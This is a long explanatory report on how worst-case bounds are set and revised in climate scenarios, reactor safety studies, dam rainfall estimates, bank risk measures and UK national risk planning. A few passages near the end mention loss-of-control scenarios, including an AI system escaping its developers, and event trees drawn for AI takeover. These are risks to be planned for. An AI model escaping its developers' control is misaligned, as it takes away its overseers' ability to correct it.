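Hausfather and colleagues looked for the warming researchers would have expected without climate policy. The no-policy scenarios collected for the IPCC's latest assessment average about 3.5 °C by 2100. The Medium scenario reached about 2.8 °C in the draft data, so expected warming fell by around 0.7 °C. The other 1 °C is the gap between the old expectation and the old worst case.

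Nobody can observe a world without climate policy, and Hausfather and colleagues say the question has no precise answer. Many of the scenarios they averaged were recent enough to include some of the fall in clean energy prices, which would make the 0.7 °C figure slightly too low. Climate Action Tracker, a group that analyses government policies, lowered its warming projection by 1 °C, from 3.6 °C in 2015 to 2.6 °C in 2026.

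Scientists also disagree about whether the old maximum was ever realistic. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new set, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was not implausible in 2010 and that people had since made it implausible. Hausfather and colleagues doubt that a tripling of emissions was ever very plausible, although they think a doubling was. If Smith is right, more of the fall in the maximum is an achievement and less of it is the correction of an estimate that was too high from the start.

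### How politicians and sceptics used the news

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted" that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The New York Post and other outlets repeated the claim that the IPCC had changed its scenarios. McSweeney and colleagues replied that the IPCC neither designs nor owns the scenarios, had not called any of them wrong, and only assesses research that others publish. The designers of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, had offered it as a possibility to explore rather than a prediction, so a lower emissions path does not prove it wrong.

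Critics were attacking the scenario before the announcement. A White House order of May 2025 had listed its use by federal agencies as an example of misleading science, on the grounds that it was a worst case built on very unlikely coal use. Hausfather and other climate scientists had made a similar argument for years. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, went further in *RCP8.5*, claiming that the scenario had propped up a "crisis" narrative and misinformed costly rules. It also acknowledged that nobody had designed RCP8.5 as a baseline.

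Scientists defended the revision as routine, but some accepted part of the complaint. Schmidt called the idea of a sudden reversal "bad faith" because the research community had planned the update for years. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there was "a reasonable criticism" of how people had used the scenario.

Pielke thinks tens of thousands of studies now need careful reconsideration. How much each one needs depends on what it claimed. A study that predicts a city will flood in 2100 under RCP8.5 needs a new date or probability, but a study of floods at 3 °C of warming can stand, because the climate at 3 °C is much the same however quickly the world gets there. In 2021 the IPCC needed the highest scenario to describe the climate at 3 or 4 °C, because too few models reached those temperatures without it.

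Schmidt adds that an input set too high can sometimes offset a model that responds too weakly. In one comparison of ice-sheet models, none melted Greenland as fast as satellites and other instruments had observed, even with the warming of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario. Two errors that partly cancel are a poor basis for planning, but they show why a lower emissions path need not lower the estimate for every kind of harm.

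Pielke also predicts that climate scientists will face political pressure to find larger changes from causes other than emissions, though he accepts that such findings could be legitimate. If the new simulations give wider ranges, some readers will already have a reason to distrust them.

### Danger thresholds that moved down

In 2001 the IPCC published a diagram of five columns, each showing one "reason for concern" about climate change: damage to vulnerable ecosystems and cultures, extreme weather, unequal effects on different people, total worldwide damage, and large-scale events such as the loss of an ice sheet. Height on a column represents warming, and the colour changes from white through yellow to red as the risk rises. Scientists nicknamed the columns "burning embers".

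The diagram's red, which marks high risk, has moved to lower temperatures in successive versions. According to the campaign group Greenpeace's *After purple, will we be heading towards black?*, the 2001 diagram showed mostly moderate risk at 2 °C, with high risk appearing only for vulnerable systems. The 2009 update that Gulledge cited put high risk at lower temperatures. In 2014 the IPCC added purple for very high risk. According to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, the 2022 assessment lowered the transition temperatures in all five columns.

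The column for large-scale events covers tipping points, at which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Around 2001, IPCC authors considered such events likely only above about 5 °C of warming. In 2022 they put the change from moderate to high risk between 1.5 and 2.5 °C, with medium confidence, and the change to very high risk between 2.5 and 4 °C, with low confidence. In *Dataset corresponding to the « Reasons for concern » about climate change impacts*, Marbaix attributes the lower threshold at least partly to new assessments of the ice sheets.

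A lower danger threshold can outweigh better news about emissions. Hausfather's model puts the highest emissions path of 2001 at 4.6 °C in 2100, just short of the threshold that scientists then had in mind. The Medium path of 2026 reaches only 2.9 °C, but that is above the whole band where high risk now begins. The comparison is rough because "likely" and "high risk" are not identical labels. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj, in *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* (2026), welcomed the end of the highest scenario but added that the risks at lower levels of warming are often worse than scientists had thought. At 2 °C, the world could lose most of its coral reefs, and severe drought could leave another 410 million city dwellers short of water.

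If every edition of the diagram had been an unbiased best estimate, new evidence should have raised the thresholds about as often as it lowered them. The repeated downward revisions suggest that the early editions were too optimistic, which fits Gulledge's worry. However, the same community draws all five columns from overlapping evidence, so they are not five separate tests.

The definitions have also changed. The very high category, for example, now gives special weight to irreversible damage and the limits of adaptation. According to the IPCC (2025), the columns show the risk if people adapt little or not at all, so a country that builds good flood defences could face less risk than the colour indicates.

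### A narrower range for climate sensitivity

The bounds on climate sensitivity have moved in both directions. An American scientific panel proposed 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 1979. The IPCC raised the lower end of its likely range to 2 °C in 2007 and returned it to 1.5 °C in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C, after combining evidence from physical processes, recorded warming and ancient climates.

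The revision lowered the top of the range by half a degree but raised the bottom by a full degree, so the midpoint rose from 3 to 3.25 °C. Overall, the range shifted toward a stronger response to emissions, even though its upper end fell.

The IPCC's estimate of the chance of very high climate sensitivity fell between 2013 and 2021. In 2013 it allowed up to a 10% chance that sensitivity exceeded 6 °C. In 2021 it gave a 90% range of 2 to 5 °C, which leaves roughly a 5% chance of anything above 5 °C. The 6 °C case that Sutton proposed as a plausible high-impact scenario is now harder to defend. A planner who adopted it in 2018 would have had good reason to revise the plan in 2021, even though the original choice was not a mistake.

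### What a published bound needs

A worst-case estimate should state its date, because the data behind it can become outdated. SSP5-8.5 used data that ended in 2015, so several of the years it projected had already passed when the IPCC used its results in 2021. The earlier RCP8.5 scenario dated from a period of rapid coal growth, but researchers kept citing it long after that growth had stopped.

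A worst-case estimate also needs to be published with its assumptions, especially those that people can change through their decisions. Hausfather's results support a statement such as "as of September 2026, we are 95% confident that warming in 2100 will be below 4.4 °C if emissions follow High". That bound depends on one simple climate model and on a scenario that leaves out the damage climate change would do to the economy. Removing the condition about emissions would require a probability that they exceed High, which the scenario's designers declined to give. If the assumptions are stated, readers could see whether the next revision came from a change in emissions or in climate science.

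The third requirement is a rule for changing the maximum. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their objection in 2017, and the replacement came nine years later, when the next round of modelling was due. Schmidt considers a decade far too long and thinks annual updates are achievable if funders pay for them. Scientists could also have agreed in advance to review the maximum if actual emissions stayed a set amount below it for a set number of years. Such a rule would have started a review well before 2026 and made it harder to present the revision as an admission of fault.

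The rule should say who decides. In *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee*, Pielke reports that 16 of the 29 people credited with the new scenario data work at one of two European institutes, and that many of those involved have designed scenarios for two decades. Van Vuuren and colleagues had enlarged their steering committee, consulted an advisory group of more than 80 people and opened the proposal to public review. Outsiders could comment, but the steering committee still chose the scenarios.

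The rule also has to cover revisions that improve the outlook and revisions that worsen it, since the emissions maximum fell, which improved it, while the danger thresholds also fell, which worsened it. The same applies to the flood that a dam must withstand and to an AI developer's capability threshold. If whoever controls a limit can raise it without first stating what evidence would justify the change, outsiders can't tell whether the danger has shrunk or the limit had become inconvenient.

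## How do nuclear, dam and bank regulators put a number on the tail?

Dam engineers have to settle on a number for the worst case because a spillway must be built to a particular size, whereas the designers of climate scenarios could decline to say how likely their highest emissions path was. For more than 75 years, American engineers have set a maximum rainfall for dams to withstand. Reactor regulators began setting limits for accidents at about the same time as the dam engineers, and bank regulators began setting them for trading losses in the 1990s. The original limit failed in all three fields, and regulators had to rethink it.

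### The worst credible reactor accident

America's first reactor safety committee relied on distance. Its formula set the radius of the empty zone around a reactor, in miles, at 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. A 250-megawatt reactor at the Hanford weapons site in Washington State therefore needed a radius of five miles. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that the rule quickly became unworkable even at Hanford, which was large and remote.

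Designers relied instead on the "maximum credible accident", later renamed the design-basis accident. They listed the accidents they thought credible, such as a burst cooling pipe or the loss of outside electricity, and designed safety systems to handle each one. They left out meteor strikes, which they considered possible but not credible. Judging accidents by whether they are "credible" implies a probability cut-off but doesn't specify one, and the same is true of Curry's test for plausible climate scenarios.

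In 1957 Congress was deciding how far the government should insure the public against reactor accidents, and it needed an upper limit on the damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, supplied one in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740). Time magazine later summarised its worst case as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and about $7 billion of damage.

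Nobody knew how to calculate the probability of such an accident. According to *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021), the AEC polled experts and reported a figure of around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that no one would ever know the exact value. Some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that one could be found.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted the 3,400 deaths for years. A 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, predicted a worse accident because reactors had grown. The AEC hired a contractor to show that such an accident was improbable. One of the contractor's methods implied up to one major accident in 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another put the chance at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per reactor per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would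 run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents.

### How an event tree works

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate both the consequences and the probabilities of reactor accidents. About 60 people worked on the project for three years, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear plant, with the kind of table of scenarios, probabilities and damage that Kaplan and Garrick later described.

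Rasmussen's team used event trees. An event tree starts with one failure and splits into two branches at each safety system, one where the system works and one where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events.

This example follows the real steps of a reactor risk calculation, but with invented numbers. A large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and electric power then fails 1% of the time. The emergency cooling fails 1% of the time with power and can't run without it. If the core melts, the containment building fails 10% of the time with power for its water sprays and 50% of the time without.

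| Power | Cooling | Containment | Chance once the pipe has burst | Chance per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | Not needed | 98.01% | 1 in 1,020 | No melt |
| Works | Fails | Holds | 0.891% | 1 in 112,000 | Melt, no large release |
| Works | Fails | Fails | 0.099% | 1 in 1 million | Melt and large release |
| Fails | Cannot run | Holds | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 | Melt, no large release |
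| Fails | Cannot run | Fails | 0.5% | 1 in 200,000 | Melt and large release |

The last four rows add up to about one melt in 50,000 years, and the two rows with a large release add up to about one release in 167,000 years. An analyst who ignored the power supply and treated the cooling and containment as independent would multiply 1 in 1,000 by 1% and by 10%, and get one release in a million years, about a sixth of the rate in the table.

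The failure probabilities come from fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Shared causes make it more likely that parts fail together. If two pumps each fail once in 100 tries, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from bad maintenance that affects both pumps, both will fail about once in 1,000. Researchers have also drawn event and fault trees for an AI takeover, though Koessler and Schuett suspect in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) that they are too simplistic on their own.

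### What the Reactor Safety Study found

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year. They estimated that a melt would most likely cause less than one death and under $1 million of damage outside the plant. The largest accident they calculated would kill 3,300 people within about a year, with a chance of one in a billion. That accident required the largest release, the worst weather and wind blowing towards a crowded area, a combination they expected in fewer than one melt in 10,000.

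| Early deaths | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |

The table covers the severe accidents that the most likely outcome leaves out, but it counts only people who die soon after the accident. The main report estimated that the largest accident would also cause 1,500 fatal cancers a year among 10 million people. If that rate lasted for 30 years, the total would be 45,000, more than 13 times the number of early deaths. The graphs in the executive summary, which compared reactors with plane crashes and meteorites, left out these cancers.

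The team thought its probabilities were uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, common-cause failures that nobody could quantify, and poor statistics. They could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low.

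Their best example involved control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three will fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in 100 takes the other two rods with it, all three will fail once in a million tries. The team reported the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The ordinary average is one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and his colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Bates's estimate of AI risk is either 1.6% or 9.65%, depending on the same choice between averages.

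Error bounds that are too narrow can also make the mean estimate of risk too low. Suppose the yearly chance of a core melt is uncertain and follows a lognormal distribution with a median of one in 20,000. If the 95th percentile is five times the median, the mean is about one in 12,400. If it is 20 times the median, the mean is about one in 3,800.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* also found the study's error bars too narrow, by a factor of 13, but estimated that its average was most likely 12 times too high. Reviewers who agreed about the uncertainty could therefore still disagree about the risk.

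Operating experience could not settle the argument. If nothing has gone wrong in a given number of years, we can be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below roughly three divided by that number. Rasmussen's team counted almost 2,000 reactor-years, including military reactors, without an accident that affected the public, which supports a bound of about one in 670 a year. Their estimate for a core melt was 30 times lower, and the difference rested entirely on the event and fault trees.

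### Three Mile Island and later studies

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small leak that its operators misunderstood. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of risk, and Lewis and his colleagues had complained that the NRC was not acting on that finding. Little radiation escaped, the outcome Rasmussen's team had judged most likely.

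The accident is weaker evidence about the probabilities. Reactors of this general type had by then run for several hundred reactor-years in total. Over 700 reactor-years, a one in 20,000 chance of a melt each year gives a 3% chance of at least one, and the top of the study's range, one in 4,000, gives 16%. One early melt suggests that the estimate was too low but doesn't prove it.

In 1989 NRC researchers published a draft successor, NUREG-1150, which covered five plants. They carried the uncertainty in the inputs through the whole calculation and reported the spread of the results, as Lewis's group would have wanted. A regulator could then see a 95th percentile for the chance of a melt as well as a central figure. For a yes-or-no event such as a melt, a high percentile of the estimated probability is the kind of upper bound that makes sense.

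### Fukushima

Design-basis accidents stayed in the rules alongside the new probabilities. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, these accidents included a tsunami. The plant's owner, TEPCO, first designed for a wave of 3.1 metres, the height recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. The company raised this to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 the water reached 14 to 15 metres, flooded most of the backup generators and electrical panels, and led to meltdowns in three reactors.

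In 2008, TEPCO's own engineers warned managers that a tsunami could reach up to 15.7 metres. They had based the calculation on a government panel's assumption that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the offshore trench. Managers asked for further study instead of building a higher wall. The official design height had no probability attached, so they could not tell from it how much risk they were accepting while they waited.

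Rasmussen's team had made a similar mistake about American coastal plants. They treated the risk from waves as negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves "that can be expected". That reasoning holds only if the expected maximum is correct. Analysts had also usually studied reactors one at a time, although a single wave can disable several.

Five power reactors had suffered core melts by 2011, counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 2,900 reactor-years, seven times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate and just outside its stated uncertainty of a factor of five. The comparison is rough because the study covered two American designs, and Chernobyl's design was very different.

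Japan's new nuclear authority responded by telling operators to design for a wave larger than any in the historical record, so plants there are still designed for a maximum, though a higher one. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators for emergencies beyond the design basis. This equipment is useful even if the next estimate of the largest wave is also wrong.

### The largest possible rainfall

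The United States has more than 16,000 dams whose failure would probably kill people. Engineers design these dams and nuclear plants to survive the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation". The government's weather agency defined this as the greatest depth of rain "physically possible" over a given area in a given time.

The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains how engineers calculate the probable maximum precipitation for a dam. They begin with a catalogue of extreme storms and judge which of them could have happened over the dam's catchment. They then scale up each storm's rain as if the air had held as much moisture as it ever does there. If a storm dropped 600 millimetres of rain from air holding 60 millimetres of water, and the air can hold 75, they multiply 600 by 75/60 and get 750 millimetres. They apply another factor to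 adjust for mountains, and set the maximum from the resulting estimates.

The storm catalogue is patchy. One of its most important entries is a July 1942 storm near Smethport, Pennsylvania, that dropped a record 780 millimetres of rain in four and a half hours. Somebody measured that rainfall in a mason jar. Estimates of maximum rainfall for much of the eastern United States depend heavily on how far from Smethport a meteorologist thinks the storm could have occurred. Scaling storms up for moisture is a plausible safety factor, but the National Academies found no solid science behind it.

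Some storms have exceeded the supposed maximum rainfall. Those estimates were too low, but because the method gives no margin of error, the storms don't reveal the right figure. The committee also found no theory from first principles showing that rainfall has an upper limit, let alone what that limit is. A warmer atmosphere can hold more water, so a limit based on old storms may become outdated. Federal work on the estimates stopped in 1999, and some regions still use figures more than 60 years old.

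The committee therefore proposed redefining the maximum as the depth of rain with an "extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" for a stated climate period. The old maximum had in practice always been a percentile, but nobody had specified which one. Rough estimates of the annual chance of exceeding it range from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. Two dams built for the "maximum" could therefore differ a thousandfold in risk without their owners knowing.

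A stated probability lets people ask how many failures they will accept. The committee estimated that if every high-hazard dam were built for a one-in-10,000 storm, about two a year would be exposed to catastrophic failure. If they were built for a one-in-a-million storm, it would be about one every 60 years. The committee thought two a year would be unacceptable, but it left the choice of probability to federal and state agencies because that choice depends on society's values as well as on meteorology.

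The new figure is much harder to calculate than the old one because rainfall records cover decades or perhaps a century, and the target is a storm that comes at most once in 10,000 years. The committee hopes that within the next decade, detailed climate models will simulate enough weather to count such storms. But half of the high-hazard dams have catchments smaller than 20 square kilometres, where the worst storms are short, local and difficult to simulate. Rainfall records will also be too short to check the models' estimate of a one-in-a-million-year storm.

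The committee also worried that a sudden large change in the estimates would undermine confidence. It suggested using the models to estimate how improbable the updated traditional estimates are, and using the result to guide the choice of official probability. This would spare dam owners a sudden change, but existing practice would then help to decide what level of risk counts as acceptable.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

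Banks get new data every trading day. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, issued rules that let large banks use a statistic called value at risk to set the capital they hold against trading losses. A 99% value at risk of $50 million over ten days means the bank should lose more than $50 million in only one ten-day period in 100.

A simple way to calculate the one-day figure is to apply each of the past 500 days' price changes to today's holdings and rank the results. The fifth-worst loss is roughly the 99% value at risk. Supervisors can check the figure by counting the days on which the bank's losses exceed it. They would expect two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days, and if there are ten, the rules require the bank to hold more capital.

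Banks' risk figures failed badly in the financial crisis. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs reported price moves of 25 standard deviations, several days in a row. If price moves followed a normal distribution, nobody would expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. Much of the trouble was that banks had fitted their models to calm years, and a 99th percentile calculated from calm days is a poor guide to losses in a panic.

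Another weakness of value at risk, which better data would not fix, is that it marks where the tail starts and ignores the losses beyond that point. Suppose a loan has a 0.7% chance of losing $100 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its 99% value at risk is zero, because the loss is rarer than one in 100. Two such loans, if independent, have a 1.4% chance of at least one loss, so their combined value at risk is $100 million, but if the bank puts each loan on a separate trading desk, both desks can report a value at risk of zero.

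Expected shortfall at the 97.5% level is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of outcomes, which is $28 million for one of these loans and $56 million for both. In 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing 99% value at risk with 97.5% expected shortfall, and it adopted the change in 2016. It chose 97.5% because the two measures are then nearly equal for normally distributed losses, so the capital requirement rises mainly for banks with fat-tailed losses.

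The table compares them for a normal distribution and for a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with fat tails. The first row is in standard deviations, and the second is in units of the t distribution's scale parameter.

| Distribution of losses | 99% value at risk | 97.5% expected shortfall | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.33 | 2.34 | 3.09 |
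| Student t, three degrees of freedom | 4.54 | 5.04 | 10.21 |

One standard deviation of the t distribution is 1.73 scale units. Compared with a normal distribution that has the same standard deviation, its fat tail raises value at risk by 13%, expected shortfall by 24% and the one-in-1,000 loss by 91%. Expected shortfall therefore reflects more of the fat tail than value at risk does, but far from all of it. If the tail is fat enough to make the average loss infinite, as with the log-Cauchy losses earlier, value at risk still exists but expected shortfall doesn't.

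The new rules also require banks to calculate expected shortfall from a period of market stress, and to assume that some holdings would take up to 120 days to sell instead of ten. These changes address the problem of relying on data from calm years more directly than the switch to expected shortfall does. Expected shortfall is harder to check than value at risk because it depends on the size of the losses on a few very bad days, so supervisors still test banks' models by counting how often losses exceed value at risk.

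### Stress tests

A crisis may not resemble anything in a bank's past data, so regulators also use stress tests, in which they describe a bad future and banks calculate what they would lose in it. In 2009 American regulators tested the 19 largest banks against a deeper recession than forecasters expected and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The scenario assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% that year. It actually averaged 9.3%, but 2010 was milder than the scenario.

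Bank stress tests usually don't assign probabilities to their scenarios, so passing one shows only that a bank would survive that scenario. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the European test, which did not include a government default on the bonds that banks meant to keep. By October it needed a rescue, after investors worried about its southern European government debt and stopped lending to it.

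Some supervisors now also require reverse stress tests, in which a bank assumes that it has failed and works backwards to the events that could have caused the failure. The bank starts with the harm, as Sharpe wanted climate scientists to do, and traces its causes, as in a fault tree. A reverse test can uncover a weakness that nobody thought to put in a scenario, but the bank still has to judge how likely the events are.

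## What happened when governments were told to plan for the worst case?

A 1978 American rule required federal agencies to describe the worst case in public when they lacked important information about the harm a project, such as a dam, oil port or weedkiller, might do. The agency that wanted the project wrote the worst case itself, whereas banks don't write the scenarios for their own stress tests, but opponents could sue if the agency described it badly. The government scrapped the rule in 1986. Britain writes a worst case for every major national risk, and some of these have turned out far too high and others far too low.

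### The American worst-case rule

The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects in advance, in documents called environmental impact statements. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality wrote a rule in 1978 for gaps in the evidence for these statements, and announced a replacement in 1986. The 1978 rule required an agency to fill a gap unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how (Council on Environmental Quality, 1986). In either case, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it still went ahead, it had to publish a worst-case analysis and indicate how probable that case was.

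As written, the rule came close to what Kaplan and Garrick wanted, a scenario with its damage and its probability. But it set no limit on how improbable a case an agency had to consider. In 1983 a federal appeals court told the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo before approving an oil port at Galveston, Texas. Agencies resented the time and expense of these analyses.

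In draft guidance in 1983, the Council first proposed requiring a worst-case analysis only for harms above some initial level of probability. Critics replied that this would weaken the study of improbable disasters, and the Council withdrew the draft. It then proposed dropping the requirement altogether. The Council on Environmental Quality (1985) worried that judges were pushing agencies beyond the "rule of reason", the legal principle that an impact statement need only be reasonably thorough. Of the 184 comments on the proposal, 81 came from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. In its final decision, the Council called the worst-case requirement "unproductive and ineffective" and liable to "breed endless hypothesis and speculation".

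Under the 1986 rule, agencies still had to disclose what information was missing and obtain it if they could afford to. Otherwise they had to explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the harm by generally accepted methods. They also had to cover low-probability catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and was not based on "pure conjecture".

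An agency therefore no longer had to imagine the worst case, but it could not ignore a disaster just because it was improbable. The test resembles the one Gavin Schmidt proposed for climate scenarios, though it is harder to apply to a new technology, which may be dangerous before anyone has much evidence about it. The new wording also dropped the old instruction to indicate a probability.

One appeals court kept requiring worst-case analyses after the 1978 rule was repealed, holding that the rule had only written down a duty that already existed under the Act. The case concerned a ski resort that the Forest Service wanted to permit in the Methow Valley in Washington State. The Forest Service thought the resort might shrink the local deer herd by 15%, while the state's game department feared a much bigger loss. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court unanimously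 found no such duty in the Act and accepted the Council on Environmental Quality's reasons for repealing the rule.

The clause on catastrophes stayed in force for almost 39 years. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) abolished all of these regulations from 11 April 2025, and the Council made the removal final in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Council had concluded that it lacked the authority to bind other agencies, which now follow their own procedures. The duty to study an improbable catastrophe may therefore depend on which agency is in charge. Since 2023 the Act itself has required agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but it doesn't contain the clause that counted low-probability catastrophes as foreseeable.

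### How Britain builds a reasonable worst case

The British government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Each entry describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, describes it as a subjective judgment, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

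The department responsible for a risk writes the scenario with the help of experts. Cabinet Office instructions released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) require it to be "challenging yet plausible". Groups of outside specialists review the draft, the department scores it, and the government's chief scientific adviser and ministers approve the whole set. The current scores for likelihood are:

| Score | Chance of the scenario happening |
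|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

These are chances over five years for accidents and natural hazards, but over two years for attacks, because threats from people change faster. The same likelihood score therefore means different things for a flood and a cyberattack, since a 5% chance over two years is about 12% over five. Departments also score impact from 1 to 5, using the most severe of several kinds of harm. In the 2023 edition the top level began at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 2,000 people would get the same score as one that killed 500,000.

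Unlike most climate scenarios and bank stress tests, these worst cases have rough probabilities. The 2026 register puts the chance of a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill at 5–25% within five years. A hospital manager can use that range to plan, even though its upper bound is five times the lower.

A worst-case estimate depends heavily on which scenarios officials consider too unlikely to plan for. For years the UK's planning figure for pandemic flu was 750,000 deaths, assuming that up to 2.5% of people with symptoms would die. That implies about 30 million people ill, or half the country. The planning document, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, acknowledged that such high rates of illness and death were unlikely to occur together but still recommended the figure.

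The official death estimate for coronaviruses was far too low. The peer who opened a debate in the House of Lords (2023) recalled officials telling his committee that a coronavirus pandemic might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time he spoke, Covid-19 had killed some 211,000 people in Britain. The flu scenario was large enough, but nobody had written one for a coronavirus as deadly as a bad flu.

The Lords committee blamed the process more than any single estimate. Departments did the work largely in private, with little independent challenge, and some of the scientists meant to check the assessment lacked the security clearance to read all of it. The committee saw part of the classified version in June 2021 and concluded that much of it didn't need to be secret. Roger Hargreaves, the official in charge of the process, told the committee that finding independent challenge was probably his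 highest priority for the next round.

The UK's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with the "spirit" of that report. The 2023 National Risk Register revealed more of the classified material and added variations on some scenarios where planners needed them, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. In its first report, in July 2024, the Covid inquiry still thought officials relied too heavily on a single scenario for each risk. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios, and planning to prevent disasters as well as cope with them.

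### Where AI fits in the register

The current register, published on 14 July 2026, covers 95 risks, but AI is not one of them. The government classes AI as a "chronic" risk, like climate change and antibiotic resistance, and assesses it by a different method in the Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. AI therefore has no reasonable worst case in the register and no score for likelihood or impact.

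AI appears in the UK's National Risk Register as something that makes other risks worse, especially by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The 2026 edition adds attacks on data centres, water companies and police systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that officials rated all three "moderate", which means up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

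In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the technology department's AI risk register already did (Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). So officials have written such scenarios, but the public can't learn from the national register how bad or how likely they are. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures for policymakers to test their plans against. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), they run from slow progress to a take-off that brings rapid growth, widespread job losses and "severe risks". *AI Scenarios 2030* carries a notice that it is not government policy.

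"Chronic" is a fair description of slow job losses or a growing dependence on AI. But an AI system that escaped its developers, or helped somebody release a virus, would be a sudden emergency, which is what the register is designed for. The government could reply that it prepares for consequences that many disasters share, such as power cuts and overwhelmed hospitals. That preparation covers the aftermath reasonably well, but it doesn't help anyone decide how much to spend on stopping such a system.

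### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

On 16 July 2009, in the early months of the swine flu pandemic, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK. It assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die. At the other end of the range, 5% would fall ill and about 3,100 people would die. The government lowered the worst case twice as evidence came in:

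| Worst case published | UK deaths | Deaths recorded around then |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2009 | 65,000 | 10 (6 July) |
| 3 September | 19,000 | 60 (21 August) |
| 22 October | 1,000 | 137 (29 October) |

By 18 March 2010 the recorded total was 457. The government had spent £1.2 billion.

Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, led the official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), which judged the response "proportionate and effective". Ministers had expected too much of the modellers, who could not make reliable forecasts until they had better data. Hine also noticed that officials who know little in an emergency tend to assume the worst and spend accordingly. The alternative is to plan for the most likely outcome, watch events closely and change course if necessary. She wanted ministers to choose between the two deliberately.

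Hine made a similar point about the 750,000 deaths in the flu plan. She did not propose a better number, but thought ministers should consider whether they were willing to pay to cope with that many. Otherwise a country can have a very alarming worst case on paper while its hospitals are built for something much milder. The review also recommended reworking the science and terminology of the "reasonable worst case", according to Straight Statistics' *Dame Deirdre’s still-unanswered questions on swine flu*.

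### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

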